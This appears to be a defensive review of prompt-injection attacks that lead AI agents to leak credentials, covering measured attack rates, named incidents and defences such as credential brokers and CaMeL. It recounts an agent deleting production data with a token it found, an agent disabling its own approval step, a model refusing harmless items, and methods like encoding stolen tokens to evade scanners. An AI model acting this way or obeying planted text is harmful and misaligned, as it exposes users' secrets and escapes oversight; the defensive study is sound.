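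All these models are at least one release behind the current leaders, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Rates are trending lower at both companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. For Google, the nearest figure is the 92.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Perplexity's adaptive test, but it can't be used to estimate how Gemini 4 would do.

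These numbers can't be used to rank the companies because the tests differed. Anthropic's 0.41% is for coding, OpenAI's 3.77% covers several kinds of agent, and Perplexity's attackers had 64 attempts at each browsing task. The setting alone can change the result a great deal. VentureBeat reports that, without extra safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, never succeeded in 200 attempts on a restricted coding task, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent worked through a graphical interface. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a large public competition, also found that attack strategies generally succeeded less often against coding agents, and that the most successful strategies mostly differed from one setting to another.

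A product can also behave differently from the model inside it. Rahman and Kim tried several of their reframed pages on ChatGPT, using their own account and a fake secret, and it didn't leak the secret in any of 48 trials. On some of the same pages, GPT-4o had leaked the token every time when accessed through OpenAI's API. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT used a different model, a filter or stricter instructions.

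### Where the 85% figure comes from

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) is the source of the often-repeated claim that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeed more than 85% of the time. The paper reviews 78 studies and includes no attack experiments of its own. Its summary gives the figure as the success rate of adaptive attacks against "state-of-the-art defenses".

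The closest match in the review is a table of six detectors, programs that screen text for injections. Earlier tests had found that fewer than 12% of attacks got past any of them. Maloyan and Namiot credit Nasr and colleagues with the finding that adaptive attackers got past them between 78% and 93% of the time. These six rates average 86%, which may be the source of the claim, although three of the six are 85% or lower. Most of the detectors are general filters not specific to coding, and the rates measure how often an attack defeats a detector, not how often a coding agent hands over a file.

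The review also uses "85%+" for a different result. In a test of 17 types of attack on MCP, at least 85% worked against one or more platforms. A type counts even if it worked against only one platform, so the figure doesn't show how often attacks succeed against any particular agent. The review is careless with other numbers too, giving 42 attack techniques and 18 defences in its summary but 31 and 12 in its list of contributions.

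*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested a fixed set of 314 attacks against the coding agent Cursor in five kinds of project, and between 66.9% and 84.1% succeeded. A follow-up, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), gives a wider range of 41% to 84% for the same attacks.

The models' age explains part of the contrast with the 0.41% for Fable 5, but where the researchers planted the text probably matters too. They put it in coding rule files, and agents give instruction files like these more weight than a web page.

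## What the cases share, and why the agent's intent does not settle the outcome

Attack success rates cover only cases where planted text has to get past a model. The table below compares those cases with others where the secret was exposed or misused in another way.

| Case | What steered the agent | The agent's task | Authority used | How the secret left | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An outsider's email | Answering a work question | The employee's | In an image's address | None known |
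| Comment and Control | A stranger's text on GitHub | Reviewing code or handling an issue | The workflow's | In a GitHub comment or file | None (demonstration) |
| Cline | An issue title | Sorting a new issue | The triage job's, then a release job's | Probably through a poisoned cache | An altered release with about 4,000 downloads |
| BioShocking | A puzzle page | Winning a game | The user's GitHub login | As the puzzle's answer | None (demonstration) |
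| Forged click | Another browser extension | A ready-made task | The user's logins | No route shown | None (demonstration) |
| WhatsApp | A tool's description | Sending a message | The user's WhatsApp account | In a WhatsApp message | None (demonstration) |
| postmark-mcp | Nothing; the server's code added a recipient | Sending an email | The company's Postmark token | By blind copy | Likely, but no published count |
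| Fake Sentry error | A stranger's error report | Fixing an error | The developer's account | Through an installed package | None (harmless test package) |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads | A planted file | The user's task, after "setting up tools" | The user's account | It didn't; software blocked the package | None known |
| Coding assistant | Nothing but a missing file | Reviewing code | The developer's account | Into the session's text; destination unknown | Live passwords exposed |
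| PocketOS | Nothing but a credential error | Working on a test system | A token the agent found | It didn't; the agent used it | Production data and backups deleted |
| Binance | Intruders on an engineer's computer | Not disclosed | The engineer's login, perhaps also the tool's own access | From a colleague's computer | About $6.34 billion |

The confirmed losses are at Cline, PocketOS and Binance, and there is no evidence that an agent gave a secret to an attacker in any of them. Cline's triage agent never had the publishing token, the PocketOS agent used its token immediately, and Binance hasn't said what its tool did. The clearest examples of an agent giving a secret to an attacker are all demonstrations.

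### What a leak needs

A secret can leak only if the agent or a program it starts can reach the secret, there is a channel for sending it out, and something steers the secret into that channel. Willison's lethal trifecta is similar but has untrusted content in place of steering. Steering also covers an intruder with a hijacked login, the agent's own mistake, and the line of code in postmark-mcp that copied the email without affecting the model.

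If any of these is missing, the secret doesn't get out. The forged click could start a task that read the user's Gmail, but nobody showed a way for the messages to reach the attacker. The planted AGENTS.md file steered the customer's agent, but security software blocked the package before it could send anything.

The chance of a leak is therefore a product:

P(leak) = P(secret in reach) × P(way out, given reach) × P(steering works, given both)

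An administrator can make either of the first two terms zero by taking the key off the machine or closing the connection. Training a model only lowers the last term, and even a test in which every attack fails can't show that that term is zero.

People can easily overlook a way for data to leave a system. Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, says that an injection's impact grows with the agent's privileges and that a browser AI that can only summarise is low-risk. That is mostly right, but in EchoLeak, displaying Copilot's answer was enough to send the data out.

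Measures that only keep secrets from leaving would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, where the agent used the token itself.

### Where intent comes in

An agent's intent here means the aims its training and instructions give it, as far as its actions show them. Good intent can prevent a leak if the model receives an instruction it should refuse. The postmark-mcp case involved no such instruction, and a model that wanted to help the thief could have made the same request. The forged click gave the agent a task that Anthropic had written. The coding assistant that read every environment variable was trying to finish a code review, and a less persistent one might have stopped at the missing file.

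A legitimate source can also lead an agent to malicious code. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt to guide language models. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that researchers had found such files on 120 domains referring to unclaimed names. A criminal could claim one of these names and publish malware under it. An agent following the site's genuine directions would then install the malware.

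Becca Lynch of NVIDIA ran a similar test, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). Lynch submitted a pull request that added a malicious package to a project's list of required packages. The coding agent Cursor, set to run commands without asking, installed it. Installing listed packages is among the most routine tasks a coding agent does.

In other cases the text contains an instruction the model should refuse, but the model follows it anyway. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, writes that a model may obey planted text "without awareness that the source is untrusted". That can't explain every case, because after following an attack, the models that Chen and colleagues tested could usually recognise it when asked to classify the page.

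*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a borderline example from GitHub. The owner of a small game bot had a coding agent build features that its users requested. One user asked for a new command and, in hidden text, for a secret award of a million points whenever anyone used it. The user also asked the agent to keep the award secret during review, which should have been a warning. Without that request, the agent would have had little reason to think the owner didn't want the feature.

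The systems that hold the data can't take the agent's intent into account. Kale's article in SC Media lists what the usual layers of access control verify: who the agent is, what it can access, whose authority it carries and what has changed since login. None of them verifies that the user asked for the action. An email service that receives a valid token will send the message whether the agent meant well, misread a web page or followed an intruder's instructions.

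### What better training achieves

The strongest objection is that a well-trained model refuses more injections, so its dispositions do affect the outcome. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* provides good evidence for this. It analyses a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The model's family and training mattered more than its general capability, so a developer can't just wait for more capable models to solve the problem.

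Nakibly and Babo found the same kind of difference with real attacks. They gave five models 43 attacks that people had posted on GitHub, along with imitation tools that recorded each action without performing it. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, fully or partly carried out eight attacks, and the other four models carried out none. But companies have a reason to choose a small, fast model for an agent that runs on every new issue.

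Caution can also keep an agent from doing its job. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, so an attacker could have blocked its work without stealing anything. It also gave no answer to six items after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

Better training therefore lowers the chance that a given attempt works, but an attacker may be able to keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the others. Each attempt fails with probability 0.99, so 500 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one success is:

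1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 500. If better training cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the chance in 500 attempts falls to about 39%, and the attacker needs about 5,000 attempts to get back to 99.3%. The extra attempts may take little effort if a program writes them.

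Willison concludes from this kind of reasoning that a filter catching 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" for security. That goes too far when the attacker gets only a few tries. Someone who wants one employee's assistant to read a planted email probably can't send 500 of them without anyone noticing.

### When attempts are not independent

A 1% average success rate could mean that every page has a 1% chance of working each time an agent reads it, or that one page in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who picks a page at random and repeats it 500 times still has only a 1% chance of success. To reach 99.3%, the attacker would have to write 500 different pages whose chances of working are independent. Rahman and Kim's results with GPT-4o partly fit the second case, since some of their pages worked every time and others never did.

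An adaptive attacker can also do better than the calculation suggests, and one who has practised on a copy of the agent may succeed on the first real attempt.

Attempts against different victims are not independent either. If 500 companies each face one attempt with a 1% chance of success, the expected number of thefts is five. If the attempts are independent, there will almost certainly be at least one theft but probably fewer than a dozen. If all the companies use the same model and it reacts to the text in the same way each time, the expected number is still five, but there is a 99% chance of no thefts and a 1% chance of 500. Real attacks fall somewhere in between. In the public competition, attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on weak models rarely succeeded against stronger ones.

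Detection changes the result much more. Suppose that each failed attempt has some chance of alerting the defender, who then blocks the attacker for good. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that a failure leads to a block, each attempt ends the attack with a theft with probability p, or with a block with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance that the attack eventually ends in a theft is:

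p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With up to 500 attempts, this gives:

| Chance that a failure leads to a block | Chance of theft at 1% per attempt | Chance of theft at 0.1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 39% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |

Catching one failure in ten cuts the attacker's chance from 99% to 9%. The objection about training is also stronger here, because detection increases the benefit of a safer model. The safer model cuts the risk by a little more than half without detection, and by about nine-tenths when one failure in ten leads to a block.

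On GitHub, failed attacks rarely seem to have consequences. When Nakibly and Babo checked again in November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, and only one of the targeted projects had removed an item. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but closing an issue doesn't remove its text. The accounts behind 35 of the attacks still existed. A project might add a weaker agent next year, and that agent could read the same instructions.

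### Who is responsible

Someone who sets out to steal a secret is to blame, whether or not the model should have refused. But blaming the thief doesn't help anyone else work out what to change. It seems fairest to hold the other parties responsible for the parts of the leak they could control.

Whoever sets up an agent controls much of what it can reach, including stray credentials like the token at PocketOS. In a browser, the user often decides which accounts stay logged in and whether the agent has to ask before acting.

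The product's developer controls many of the routes by which data can leave, and which signals the agent accepts as coming from the user. A user couldn't have known that Claude for Chrome accepted clicks made by scripts, so Anthropic's general rule that users are responsible for what Claude does in the browser is unconvincing in that case. A tool's maker is responsible for what the tool's code does with the data, and in the postmark-mcp case the maker was also the attacker.

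Companies disagree about where their responsibility ends. SmarterArticles reports that when OX Security described a flaw at the core of MCP in April 2026, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intentional. The same month, the public learned that Microsoft had assigned a CVE to a prompt injection in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. According to Kale, the firm that coordinated the disclosure called the assignment highly unusual. Microsoft was treating the leak as a defect in its product, not just a mistake by the model. Kale notes, however, that the patch closed only one path through which data could leak.

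Sometimes only the developer has the information needed to make the right decision. Nakibly and Babo define an attack by its victim, because the same words can be legitimate or malicious depending on who wrote them. A project member may tell the project's agent to skip an issue, while an outsider who gives the same instruction may be trying to get around a security check. GitHub records whether an author belongs to the project, but a model can't determine this from the text alone. The developer has to give the model that information or enforce the distinction outside it.

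This is becoming more important as projects use hidden notes to coordinate their own agents. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 such notes, and 47 of them recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type a note in the same format. The researchers didn't see an attacker copy a real project's note, and they didn't check whether the software that reads the notes verifies who wrote them. If it doesn't, a loyal agent could accept a forged approval, and the fault would lie with whoever set up the system to treat an unsigned comment as an approval.

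### An agent with bad aims of its own

None of the cases in the table involves an agent that wanted to steal. If flawed training produced one, it would not need an attacker's instructions, but it would use the same credentials and the same channels for sending data out. It could read any SSH key that a confused agent can read, and the server that accepts the key could not distinguish between the two agents.

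Such an agent would have advantages over an outside attacker. It would be present in every session, so it could wait for one with both a valuable secret and a way to send it out. Refusals would offer no protection, because the same model would decide whether to refuse. Limits on access would still help, even if the person setting them didn't know whether the model's aims were good. But a capable agent might look for gaps that an honest agent would never test, so limits that are adequate against mistakes might not be enough.

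The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that someone seeking money used a group of agents to take thousands of other people's credentials in under six hours. The operator supplied the aim, so the case shows how quickly an agent could act on such an aim, but not whether it would form one by itself.

Good training doesn't reliably prevent this kind of use. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) finds that most attackers would rather manipulate mainstream commercial models into ignoring their safeguards than run their own models. To make the manipulation last, attackers now plant a configuration file that the agent loads and trusts in every session. The AGENTS.md attack exploited much the same weakness in someone else's agent.

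### How often attackers try this

Many of these cases are demonstrations, which show what is possible but not how often it happens. Several groups have searched for real attempts and found few aimed at credentials.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and added results from two internet scanning services. They confirmed 15,387 injections. More than half tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense, and thousands tried to protect a site's content or identify bots. Only 13 sought confidential data, of which nine asked for the system prompt and four for other secrets. The researchers searched for known phrases, so they would have missed attacks in unfamiliar wording, which an attacker who had read the recent experiments would probably use.

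Google searched other editions of the same archive and also found only a small number of injections aimed at stealing data, most of them crude. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no count, so the increase could be a small number of pages. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, including the private emails and documents that office assistants read.

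GitHub is a better place to look for credential theft because agents there often hold keys. Nakibly and Babo of Radware searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text directed at AI. They found 2,281 examples and classed 43 as attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen of the attacks were aimed at secrets. One of these, posted to the Gemini CLI repository in July 2026, targeted the agent that looks for duplicate issues. The text claimed that the agent was in a special maintenance mode and directed it to store the workflow's GitHub token, encoded, under a harmless-looking name, where a later step might reveal it.

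The average rate is a poor guide to the risk to any one project. Gemini CLI's repository received four of the 43 attacks in less than six months, and Microsoft's agent-framework received three in July alone. Nine attacks named the target agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had studied the workflow first. Some attackers may have been researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that security testers often use. Victims can't rely on that, because the same services can receive real secrets.

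The census counted only hidden text, so it would have excluded the issue title that an attacker used against Cline, the only attack in the table that combined planted text with a confirmed loss. It also covered only a small sample of comments.

Check Point's figures suggest faster growth. The company, which sells security products, reports that detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts it observed. It infers a rise in indirect injection because attacks placed in documents or web pages tend to be longer. The inference is reasonable, but length is only a proxy for indirect injection. SmarterArticles repeats the figure as a direct count of indirect injections and writes that the WhatsApp demonstration "has become an industry", which goes beyond the evidence.

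A detection may also not be an attack, let alone a theft. When Nakibly and Babo checked 1,019 items that a language model had labelled as attacks, they confirmed only 32. Check Point's detector may be much more accurate, but counts of automatic detections still need checking. Check Point Research's *Cyber Security Report 2026* also found that 40% of the MCP systems it analysed were vulnerable, but that figure doesn't show that anyone attacked them.

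Criminals are at least preparing to use the method. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. They are advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month. One PDF contained instructions for an agent to send out every spreadsheet it could find, and one advertisement included instructions for agents to steal passwords from local files. A calendar invitation can enter the victim's calendar before they accept it, so an assistant might read it without anyone opening it. Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would process the PDF's text as intended. Underhill's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that Proofpoint had not established that exploitation was widespread.

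Other criminals and spies already use prompt injection for different purposes. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites trying to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A Russia-aligned group put an injection in its malware to disrupt AI tools that analyse malicious code, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026). Forcepoint's ten live examples, however, included at least one attempt to steal API keys.

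The low counts could partly reflect thefts that nobody noticed, especially if the agent used a valid login and its normal tools. Proofpoint's simpler explanation is that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. The Binance theft fits that explanation, since it began with a search advert and a fake job interview.

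## Which defences would have stopped which case

No single defence would have stopped all twelve cases in the previous section's first table. For each case, the middle column below gives a measure that would probably have stopped it, and the last column gives one that sounds relevant but would have made no difference.

| Case | Would probably have stopped it | Would not have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
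| EchoLeak | Loading no images from addresses the model wrote | Checking the employee's access rights |
| Comment and Control | Keeping the keys off the runner | Scanning for tokens in their usual format |
| Cline | A separate cache for the release job | A narrower token for the triage job |
| BioShocking | A browser profile not logged in to the employer's GitHub | Hiding the user's GitHub login from the model |
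| Forged click | Rejecting clicks made by scripts | Training the model to distrust web pages |
| WhatsApp | Blocking a tool whose description has changed | Sandboxing the malicious server |
| postmark-mcp | Installing only servers that Postmark published | Any training of the model |
| Fake Sentry error | Blocking packages that nobody has approved | Checking that Sentry's server was genuine |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Blocking the package, as the customer's software did | A sandbox that the agent can switch off |
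| Coding assistant | Keeping passwords out of environment variables | A filter for planted instructions |
| PocketOS | A token that could not delete production data | Limits on where data may be sent |
| Binance | A narrower deployment token | Training against prompt injection |

### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a model on examples with an instruction planted in a document, rewarding it for doing the user's task and ignoring the planted instruction. SecAlign, published in 2025, is one such method, and its successor, Meta SecAlign, applies it to larger models.

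*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking and travel tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. Two types of fixed attack succeeded 22% and 19% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. After SecAlign training, each succeeded 0.8% of the time. When there was no attack, the trained model completed 78% of tasks, up from 60%, mostly because the training had taught it to write tool calls without formatting errors.

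The researchers then let an attacking program revise its text up to 200 times for each of 61 cases, and it succeeded in 15 (25%).

Rahman and Kim tested the original SecAlign with the reframed pages that had made GPT-4o leak a token. They used a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also tried channel separation, in which the program puts the web page in a different input slot from the instructions:

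| Defence | Reframed attacks that leaked the token |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Channel separation | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| List of allowed destinations | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | 0% |

Each of these figures comes from a single run of 80 trials, and the researchers had seen large swings between identical runs, so the figures don't show that SecAlign made the model worse. Even so, neither SecAlign nor channel separation came close to closing the gap. SecAlign was working as designed, since it stopped all 20 attempts at a standard injection that had always worked on the untrained model. But its developers had trained it for text tasks, and Rahman and Kim were using it to guard a secret in an agent with tools, so resistance learned from one kind of attack may not carry over to another.

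A rule in the prompt can be just as narrow. GPT-4o did not leak the token when the rule forbade sending it "in any form". When Rahman and Kim removed that phrase but still listed specific forbidden behaviours, GPT-4o leaked the token in 39 of 80 trials.

Better model training would have helped most against attacks that relied on the model following instructions in a stranger's text, as in Comment and Control or the fake Sentry error. It could not have prevented the blind copy in postmark-mcp.

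### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter checks a page or email before the agent reads it, and either withholds it or removes the suspicious part. In tests by He and colleagues on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, four types of fixed attack succeeded 16.9% of the time on average. PromptArmor, which uses an ordinary language model to delete planted instructions, cut this to 0.5% while reducing task completion by only about three percentage points. It let through 30% of the attacks from the program that revised its text.

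Another filter, PIGuard, did nearly as well on the fixed attacks, but the agent completed 35% of harmless tasks, down from 58%. An agent can't answer a question about an email the filter has withheld.

Attackers can also evade filters by changing the spelling of their instructions. Kashyap and colleagues cite tests in which replacing letters with digits got instructions past commercial filters from Microsoft and Meta, in some cases every time, while the target model could still read them.

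A filter works better when it is told exactly what to look for. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini whether each page contained an instruction to disclose, sign, encode or send a secret. It flagged all 80 reframed pages it checked and no clean ones, but the question described the attacks they were testing. GitHub's filter, by contrast, removes HTML comments without having to judge what the text means.

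Several imperfect filters can work well together if they fail on different attacks. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1% if their failures were independent. But an attacker who can test text against all three will look for wording that they all miss, so the combined miss rate could be much higher. EchoLeak got past a classifier, a link filter and a list of approved image sites, using a different trick for each.

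### Asking the user to approve

Approval would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS if the agent had needed a person's permission to delete production data and that person had read the request. Deletions are well suited to approval because they are rare and easy to understand. Approval failed in the WhatsApp demonstration because the user saw a request to send a message but not the stolen chats, which were off the edge of the box.

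People also stop reading approval requests if an agent sends too many. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, points out that even careful people make mistakes when tired, as the security researcher Troy Hunt did when he fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. The agents on GitHub's runners ran with nobody available to approve their actions.

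An application can interrupt the user less often by asking for approval only for unusual actions, such as messaging a new recipient, changing the agent's own settings or installing a new package. It should show the full recipient and everything the agent is about to send. The program around the model has to enforce the approval step, because an agent that can edit its own settings may be able to turn it off, as GitHub Copilot did in one earlier flaw.

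### Keeping the secret with a broker

A credential broker is a separate program that holds a key and makes authenticated requests for the agent. In the earlier example of the scheduling firm, the agent emailed a customer its settings file, which contained the key to the firm's storage service. With a broker, the file would contain only the broker's address. When the agent needed a stored file, it would send the broker a request without a key. The broker would check that the firm allows this kind of request, add the key, send the request to the storage service and return the file. If the agent emailed its settings to a customer, the customer would learn the broker's address but could not use it from outside the firm's network.

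A broker that keeps credentials away from the model protects them however the model behaves, because the model can't copy a key it never receives. It would have kept the database passwords out of the coding assistant's session. In the case where a file made Claude Code send its login token to the researchers' server, a broker that attached the token only to requests for Anthropic's real address would not have sent it.

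The broker has to run somewhere the agent can't inspect. GitHub and Google both removed keys from the process that ran the agent's commands but left them in a parent process on the same runner, where the researchers read them. Keeping the keys on a separate machine, or at least under a separate user account, would have been safer.

A broker protects credentials, but not everything they give access to. The WhatsApp attack would have worked just as well through a broker, because the agent never needed the user's password to send the chats. A broker that accepts any request the agent makes becomes another confused deputy, so someone has to write rules for what each agent may request and keep them up to date. The broker also becomes a valuable target because it holds all the credentials, and it can't protect passwords that people have pasted into documents, such as the one in the BioShocking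 test.

### Tokens that do less and expire sooner

When a service must give the agent a token, it can limit the token to one task and a short time. With a token for the PocketOS test system that had no access to production, the deletion would have failed with another error. The same limit has to apply to any other token the agent can find, because the agent used one it had not been given.

Short-lived tokens help when a thief waits before using them. The altered Cline package appeared a week after the company heard that someone had its publishing credentials. A one-hour token would have expired long before then.

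A short-lived npm token alone would not have made Cline's publishing job safe. If the attacker's files were running inside that job through the poisoned cache, they could have used the token immediately. Cline needed both to stop using caches in jobs that publish and to stop keeping a long-lived npm token, as it later did.

The drawback of narrow tokens is mostly the extra administration. If a token is too narrow, legitimate jobs fail, and people under pressure may issue a broader one. An agent may look for another token, as one did at PocketOS.

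### Limiting where data can go

A firewall or the program around the model can block data from being sent anywhere except a short list of destinations. This stopped every attack in Rahman and Kim's tests, as it had to, because the attacker's server was not on the list. The block works regardless of how the attacker words the request or how the agent encodes the secret.

The researchers compared this with a guard that read outgoing data and blocked anything containing the token. When the planted text asked GPT-4o to disguise the token, for example by writing it backwards, 50% of attempts leaked it, against 57% with no guard. After the researchers improved the guard to undo the disguises they had thought of, it stopped all of those but still missed every token disguised with ROT13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along. GitHub's scanner had similarly missed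 Copilot's token when it was sent out encoded in base64.

Lists of approved destinations have gaps too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that in a sandbox that permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send secrets in a plausible message. GitHub was an approved destination in the Comment and Control attack on Copilot, and Meged leaked a secret through the public download counts on Hugging Face.

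The list therefore has to cover recipients as well as websites. In the WhatsApp demonstration, an agent that could message only the user's saved contacts would not have sent the chats to the attacker. The postmark-mcp server added its blind copy after the agent had supplied the recipient, so the check would have to happen at Postmark or on the way there. Such a rule would be easy to set for a company that emails only its own staff, but not for one that emails new customers every day.

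### Checking and fixing the version of MCP servers

Before installing an MCP server, someone can check who published it, read its code and pin it, which means recording the exact version so that the computer doesn't automatically install a later one. Pinning postmark-mcp to a version from its first two days would have blocked the line that copied emails, but someone who first installed it a week later and pinned that version would have kept the backdoor.

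Checking the publisher would have been more useful. Postmark had an official server on GitHub but had not published one on npm, so a developer who compared the two would have had reason to doubt the npm package. Developers would have had to check mcp-server-pg before installing it, because the package collected its data during installation. They can also tell npm not to run installation scripts, although some legitimate packages need them.

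When a server runs on someone else's computer, its operator can change the code at any time, so pinning a package doesn't keep the server unchanged. The application can still store a copy of each tool's description and refuse to use the tool if the description changes. This check would have caught the fact-of-the-day tool in the WhatsApp demonstration on its second run. The July 2026 revision of MCP left the check to the application's developer.

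Users who pin a version also miss later security fixes, as some users of the agents Guan attacked did, so someone has to review new versions and update the pin. None of this helps when a legitimate server returns text written by a stranger, as Sentry's did.

### CaMeL and a message to Bob

Another approach is to design the agent so that untrusted text can't choose its actions. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. They recommend building agents that can't attempt every task but are harder to misuse.

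The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. The privileged model plans the work from the user's request and never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

Willison explains CaMeL with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The work goes as follows:

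1. The privileged model reads only this request and writes a short program. The program fetches the latest email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, starts to run this program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
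4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule that permits sending only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address is already on the user's trusted list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The quarantined model might try to follow it, but it has no tool for forwarding anything, and the program has no forwarding step. A cleverer attacker could make the model return the stranger's address in place of Bob's. Willison's two-model design would then have sent the reminder to the stranger. CaMeL blocks the email at the last step because its interpreter tracks where the address came from.

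CaMeL's labels, called capabilities, record where a value came from and who may read it. They separate what came from the user from what came from someone else, which Hardy's compiler couldn't do.

### What CaMeL costs and where it stops

CaMeL stopped every fixed attack in He and colleagues' AgentDojo tests. When there was no attack, an agent with CaMeL completed 38% of its tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 58% for an undefended agent. The agent with CaMeL also used about ten times as much input text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, but these results don't support that.

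The main difficulty with CaMeL is that its privileged model has to plan before it has seen any of the data. A developer who asks an agent to fix an error wants it to read the error report and then decide what to do. CaMeL would stop the agent from choosing a command based on any Sentry report, whether fake or genuine.

Someone also has to write the rules about who may receive which data. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about such rules.

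CaMeL also relies on the privileged model's inputs being trustworthy. These include tool descriptions, which the model reads to plan. In the WhatsApp demonstration, a tool description contained the attacker's phone number, so the model could have written it into the program as though it were legitimate. A planted AGENTS.md would cause the same problem if the application passed it to the privileged model as the user's directions.

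EchoLeak would be harder for CaMeL to stop. The quarantined model could read the attacker's email along with internal documents and, without changing the plan, write an image address containing the secrets. The application would then send the secrets out when it displayed the answer. CaMeL would stop this only if its rules treated displaying an outside image as sending data.

### Extending CaMeL

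Three papers from 2026 try to extend CaMeL to more kinds of work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested groups of agents in which one agent gives tasks to others. They asked a group whose agents each ran CaMeL to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicants' database. One agent fetched the data safely, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker as well.

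Multi-CaMeL, a version of CaMeL, passes the data separately from the request, so the receiving agent's planner never reads it. In tests on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, averaged across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, ordinary CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by less than one further point for those two models.

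*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before any of it runs. In one example, a company's rule requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL might not discover until the last step, after a long analysis, that the approval is missing. CaMeLoT maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it describes that path to the privileged model, which can add the missing step. The map is approximate where the program repeats a step, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

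Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design to agents that click and type on a screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes branches for what might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. For example, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could lead the agent to click through to a malicious site.

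### Running the step again without the planted text

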